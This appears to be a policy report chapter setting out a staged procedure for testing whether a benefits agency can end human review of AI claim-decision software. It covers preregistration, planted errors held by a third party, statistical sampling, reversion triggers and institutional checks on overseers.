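Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, surveyed 29 participants in 13 adversarial collaborations. Most found the work harder than usual but the results better, and 27 said they would do it again. About a third reported that beliefs had shifted, but none said that the results favoured their opponent more. The survey covered only published or nearly published projects, so it missed collaborations that collapsed.

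An adversarial collaboration is at real risk of collapse when jobs and contracts are at stake. *Strategies, debates, and adversarial collaboration in working memory* notes that both sides have to want the collaboration and that large ones need substantial funding. Reviewers who expect to lose may never agree to a design, so the panel should set a deadline after which it writes the design itself. The panel should also watch for deals that harm claimants. A vendor and a union could easily agree on a test that protects half of the contract and half of the jobs but doesn't measure wrongful refusals.

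### Step 3: Register the plan

The panel then publishes the dated design before anyone collects data. This preregistration makes it harder for a sponsor to measure ten outcomes and report only the most favorable one, to stop the study when the results suit it, or to drop awkward claims afterwards.

In medicine, positive findings became much rarer after trial registration was introduced. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of heart drugs and supplements funded by a US government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, none were registered in advance, and 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome. All 25 later trials were registered before publication, and only two (8%) found a significant benefit.

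Twelve of the 25 did find a benefit on some other heart-related outcome. If the researchers had been free to pick their main outcome afterwards, almost half of the trials might have reported a success. Kaplan and Irvin also checked whether later trials had used tougher comparators, and found that about 60% used a placebo in both periods. But approvals of new heart drugs had been falling since about 1998, so later trials may have had fewer effective drugs to test, regardless of registration.

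The evidence from psychology depends on the type of registration. In a Registered Report, as *Practical routes to preregistration* explains, experts review the plan before data collection, and the journal promises to publish the paper whatever the results. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, examined the first hypothesis in each of 71 Registered Reports and 152 ordinary papers. They found that 44% of the Registered Reports reported support for that hypothesis, compared with 96% of the ordinary papers.

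Posting a plan without such a review seems to achieve much less. *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) compared 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 similar studies that had no registered plan. On average, 69% of results were positive in the preregistered studies and 68% in the others. The preregistered studies did have larger samples, with a median of 216 participants compared with 116.

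*Do Preregistration and Preanalysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?* (Brodeur, Cook and colleagues, 2024) examined randomised trials in 15 leading economics journals and similarly found that registration had no visible effect on selective analysis and publication unless it came with a detailed analysis plan.

Researchers chose whether and how to register, so other differences between them could explain part of these results. For example, people may submit riskier ideas as Registered Reports. Still, the pattern suggests that the agency should have outsiders review a detailed plan and should commit to publication. This need not make the research worse. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a study in which 353 researchers rated Registered Reports as more rigorous and no less novel than comparable papers.

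A vendor can run its software privately on stored claims and register the test after seeing the results, so the agency should test only claims that arrive after registration. In a noninferiority study, carelessness helps the sponsor, so the plan has to cover how investigators will look for errors as well as how they will count them. A fixed plan is inconvenient because if the vendor updates the software halfway through, the panel has to start again or publish and explain the change.

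### Step 4: Let a third party hold the test cases

A vendor can tune its software to test claims it has seen, and reviewers will find planted errors if they know which files contain them. An outside organisation, such as a university, should therefore keep the test claims and the list of those files secret. Apollo Research withheld some of its attacks from Anthropic for the same reason.

The outside organisation plants errors to measure what share of them the reviewers catch. With 200 planted errors, it can tell a catch rate of 10% from one of 40%, because the uncertainty around 40% is about seven percentage points either way. The planted errors should resemble the mistakes investigators have found in real files, including those that arise early in the process.

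*VITAL* (Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues, 2026), a framework for testing AI agents in drug development, explains why early mistakes matter. A reviewer may reject an implausible recommendation but be unable to tell that the software failed to retrieve a document if the screen doesn't show what it retrieved. A test with only visible mistakes would overstate how much the reviewers protect claimants.

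The organisation must remove every planted error before it reaches a claimant. It should also keep planted errors about as rare as real ones, because reviewers who find a mistake in every twentieth file will read more carefully than usual. That is hard for renewals, where real errors are very rare, so the measured catch rate there will probably be too high.

To measure how often the software goes wrong, which planted errors can't show, the outside organisation draws renewals at random, and experienced investigators work out the right decision without seeing what the software or the reviewer decided. By the rule of three, finding no serious errors in n renewals rules out rates above about 3/n, so the agency needs about 3,000 randomly checked renewals with no serious errors to support its 0.1% ceiling. At $100 per investigation, these checks cost about $300,000.

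Software with half the tolerable rate of serious errors would still produce at least one among 3,000 renewals 78% of the time, so a single error doesn't prove that the software is too dangerous. But the true rate could be as high as 0.16%, above the tolerable 0.1%, so the agency can't yet end review. It should correct the claimant's case at once and search other claims for the same mistake. If the vendor then changes the software, the count of tested renewals restarts at zero, because the earlier ones tested a different version. If the software stays the same, investigators can extend the sample to about 4,750 renewals, which is enough to support a rate below 0.1% if no more serious errors turn up.

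An agency that improvises this extension gives bad software a second chance. Software with a serious-error rate of exactly 0.1% would then pass about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. The panel can avoid this by registering both stages in advance:

- after 3,500 renewals without a serious error, the software passes;
- after one serious error, it passes only if investigators reach 5,200 renewals without another;
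- after two, it fails.

This plan limits the risk of passing software at the 0.1% rate to 5%, and costs at most $520,000. Software with a rate of 0.01% passes about 91% of the time. Software with a rate of 0.05% is also good enough, but it passes only about 30% of the time because the side that wants to end review has to prove its case.

### Step 5: Compare at least three arrangements

A study that compares current review only with no review lets an employer dismiss reviewers it has neglected. *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (2026) recommends comparing people alone, the model alone and both together where possible. The agency should also include a better form of review, in which people have more time and record their own decision before they see the software's.

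Suppose errors cost $4 per renewal and $300 per disability claim without review. Current review prevents 10% of this loss at $15 a claim, and improved review prevents 40% at $60. The table shows the remaining losses plus the cost of review.

| Arrangement | 70,000 renewals | 30,000 disability claims | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current review of all claims | $1.3 million | $8.6 million | $9.9 million |
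| Improved review of all claims | $4.4 million | $7.2 million | $11.6 million |
| No review | $0.3 million | $9.0 million | $9.3 million |
| Improved review of disability claims only | $0.3 million | $7.2 million | $7.5 million |

If the agency had to apply one rule to every claim, it would end review. It does much better by ending review for renewals and spending more on reviewing disability claims. But this would raise its spending on review from $1.5 million to $1.8 million. Managers who look only at their budget would therefore have little reason to include this option in the study, so the panel has to insist that they do.

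Training a second group of reviewers takes time and money, but both groups can judge the same claims, which keeps the sample smaller. If the second group does no better than the first, the agency would have evidence against the common claim that review only needs more resources.

### Step 6: Publish every result

Publishing every result prevents a sponsor from showing only its successes. *Implementing open science and reproducible research practices in mental health research* cites a finding that 98% of positive antidepressant trials were published, compared with 48% of negative ones. If half of all the trials had been positive, about two-thirds of the published trials would have been positive. Institutions also bury individual reports, such as PwC's draft on Robodebt.

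The evaluator's contract should set a publication date and cover both finished and abandoned tests. The report should give the catch rate for each type of error and the software's results for each group of claims.

The evaluator must keep some details private, because publishing them would reveal claimants' identities or show fraudsters which false claims the software accepts. The panel can see this material in full and state publicly what it has withheld and why. A sponsor may respond to mandatory publication by not commissioning an assessment. The rule from the first step removes the benefit, because the agency cannot end review without a published assessment.

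### Step 7: Withdraw review in stages

Even a good assessment describes last year's software and claims, so the agency could start by ending review only for renewals in which the claimant's circumstances haven't changed, then extend this to the other renewals three months later if no problem appears.

Afterwards, investigators should keep checking a random sample, such as 250 renewals a month. This costs $300,000 a year, more than a quarter of what the agency saves by ending review of renewals. Without these checks, the agency would depend on complaints to find errors, and the people affected may not know that the software made a mistake.

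The agency also needs a reversion trigger. Suppose review of all renewals resumes automatically if investigators find two serious errors among the 750 renewals they check in a quarter. If the true rate of serious errors is 0.01%, the chance that review resumes needlessly is about 1% a year. If the rate rises to 0.5%, the chance that review resumes within the first quarter is 89%, but by the end of that quarter up to 88 claimants could have suffered a serious error.

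A sample of this size therefore reveals problems too slowly to be the only trigger for restoring review. The agency should also restore review while it investigates any sudden rise in refusals or appeals. Burugupalli and colleagues recommend that organisations decide in advance which changes require a new validation, and a major software update is an obvious example. The triggers should cover the kinds of error that people used to catch. The rail waiver's reversion rule does not, because it depends only on track geometry.

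The agency can't return to human review if nobody can do the work. It could move its former renewal reviewers to disability claims, where better review needs more people, and require them to return if the reversion trigger is met. Disability claimants would wait longer during an emergency, but the agency wouldn't have to hire and train a new team. There is little evidence yet on how well reversion triggers work in practice.

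### Distrust of the people who check

This procedure gives a lot of power to the panel and to the organisation that holds the test cases, and either could make mistakes or come under a vendor's influence. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, starts from the idea that people can trust democracies partly because their institutions assume that officials will sometimes fail. Fixed terms and independent courts are examples. Laux proposes six principles that apply the same distrust to people who oversee AI:

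- **Justification:** an agency gives reasons for its form of oversight and tests whether the overseers can do the job.
- **Periodical mandates:** auditors rotate, so that they don't depend on pleasing one client.
- **Collective decisions:** several people decide, which limits the damage that one corrupt or mistaken person can do.
- **Limited competence of institutions:** no oversight body holds all the power, and bodies with similar expertise can check one another.
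- **Justiciability and accountability:** people can appeal against decisions, and overseers may be liable if they are negligent.
- **Transparency:** the public can see how oversight works, whether AI assists it and how the overseers performed in tests.

The principles apply both to reviewers, who influence a decision before it takes effect, and to auditors, who can only correct it later. Laux expects the principles to improve incentives more reliably than competence. Rotation may reduce competence, because auditors leave just as they have learned how a system works, so Laux suggests combining it with a minimum standard of skill. Groups can also amplify their members' errors. The proposed EU AI Act required two people to confirm a match from remote biometric identification. Laux argues that if the aim was greater accuracy, the law should have required a third person, since two people are almost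 always too few to gain from combining their judgements.

For the benefits agency, this suggests a panel of at least three people with fixed terms, and a right of appeal for claimants, the vendor and the reviewers. Laux's argument is theoretical, though, and a single principle may achieve little, just as rotation achieved little under Gujarat's old rules. Laux says the principles should not be used to argue for eliminating human control. The agency's procedure partly departs from this, because the agency can stop human review of individual renewals if reviewers do poorly in the assessment, although people would still oversee the software through samples and triggers.

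### Delay, cost and other objections

Delay can hurt people when the software is safer than the reviewers. If reviewers wrongly overturn one correct renewal in 500, a year of testing would deprive 140 people of payments, and a count of software errors would include none of them. The panel can reduce this harm by letting the software's approvals take effect at once and having people check only its refusals. A wrong approval costs public money and may leave the claimant with a debt, but a wrong refusal can leave someone unable to pay the rent. Where good evidence already shows that review does more harm than the software, the default in the first step should favour the software.

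Many agencies can't afford the full procedure. An office with 3,500 renewals a year spends $52,500 reviewing them, but investigating that many would cost $350,000, or almost seven years of review. Twenty such offices that use the same software could contribute 175 renewals each and share the result. But one office might have unusual claimants, and its 175 renewals, even if all were clean, would rule out only rates above about 1.7%. A cheaper precaution is a red team, a group that looks for errors in its colleagues' work. *The replication crisis has led to positive structural, procedural, and community changes* notes that small teams can use this method too. An office that can afford neither a shared test nor its own should probably keep reviewing renewals.

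Defaults can also protect bad human review. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) observes that a human in the loop is quickly becoming the standard answer in US rules on government AI. If review always continues when the evidence is unclear, reviewers gain from keeping it unclear. The one-year limit and the planted errors reduce this advantage. After two inconclusive assessments, the panel could adopt whichever arrangement has the lowest estimated losses and costs, and rely on samples and triggers to catch a mistake.

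People can still game a registered measure. If a false debt counts as serious only above $1,000, the vendor can limit automatic debts to $990, and the agency will report no serious errors while it sends out thousands of false bills. The outside organisation should look for errors that cluster just below the threshold. It can also register a few more measures in a sealed file and open it after the test.

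Repeated attempts are another way to game the test, so the 5% risk, like the false-pass ceiling, should cover all attempts combined. If the plan allows two attempts with a risk of 2.5% each, each attempt needs about 3,700 renewals with no serious errors.

### Matching the procedure to the stakes

An agency shouldn't spend half a million dollars deciding whether someone must check its appointment reminders. Burugupalli and colleagues offer one way to match the effort of an assessment to the system's risk. They score a system from 1 to 10 for how independently it acts, then multiply the score by factors for how hard its actions are to reverse, how hard they are to understand and how much they could affect patients. They calculate this risk before counting any benefit from human review, then test the review as one of the safeguards. An agency that followed this order couldn't call a system low-risk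 merely because somebody checks its output.

The scores still leave room for motivated judgement. In one example, a research tool that plans and carries out analyses scores 8 × 1 × 1 × 1.25 = 10, just enough for "high" risk. If its assessors had judged that it had no plausible effect on patients, it would have scored 8 and counted as "moderate". Burugupalli and colleagues therefore add minimum risk classes, so that a system that directly affects patient care always counts as at least "very high". They describe the multipliers as illustrative. Most of them work for AstraZeneca, NVIDIA or IQVIA, which have an interest in how demanding such rules become.

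A benefits agency could use a simpler scale.

| Possible harm from an uncaught error | Minimum procedure |
|---|---|
| Small and easy to reverse, such as a duplicate reminder | A written default, 300 random cases without a serious error, and a reversion trigger |
| Costly but reversible, such as an overpayment | Also a registered plan, planted errors, three arrangements and published results, possibly shared with other agencies |
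| Severe or hard to reverse, such as the loss of someone's only income | All seven steps, with an outside panel and a design that opponents have agreed on |

The 300 cases in the first row rule out error rates above about 1%, which is enough when each error costs a few dollars. The panel or the state auditor should assign systems to the rows, because managers would otherwise have a reason to describe every harm as easy to reverse. A fixed minimum would help here too, with any software that can stop a payment assigned to the last row, however rarely it stops one.
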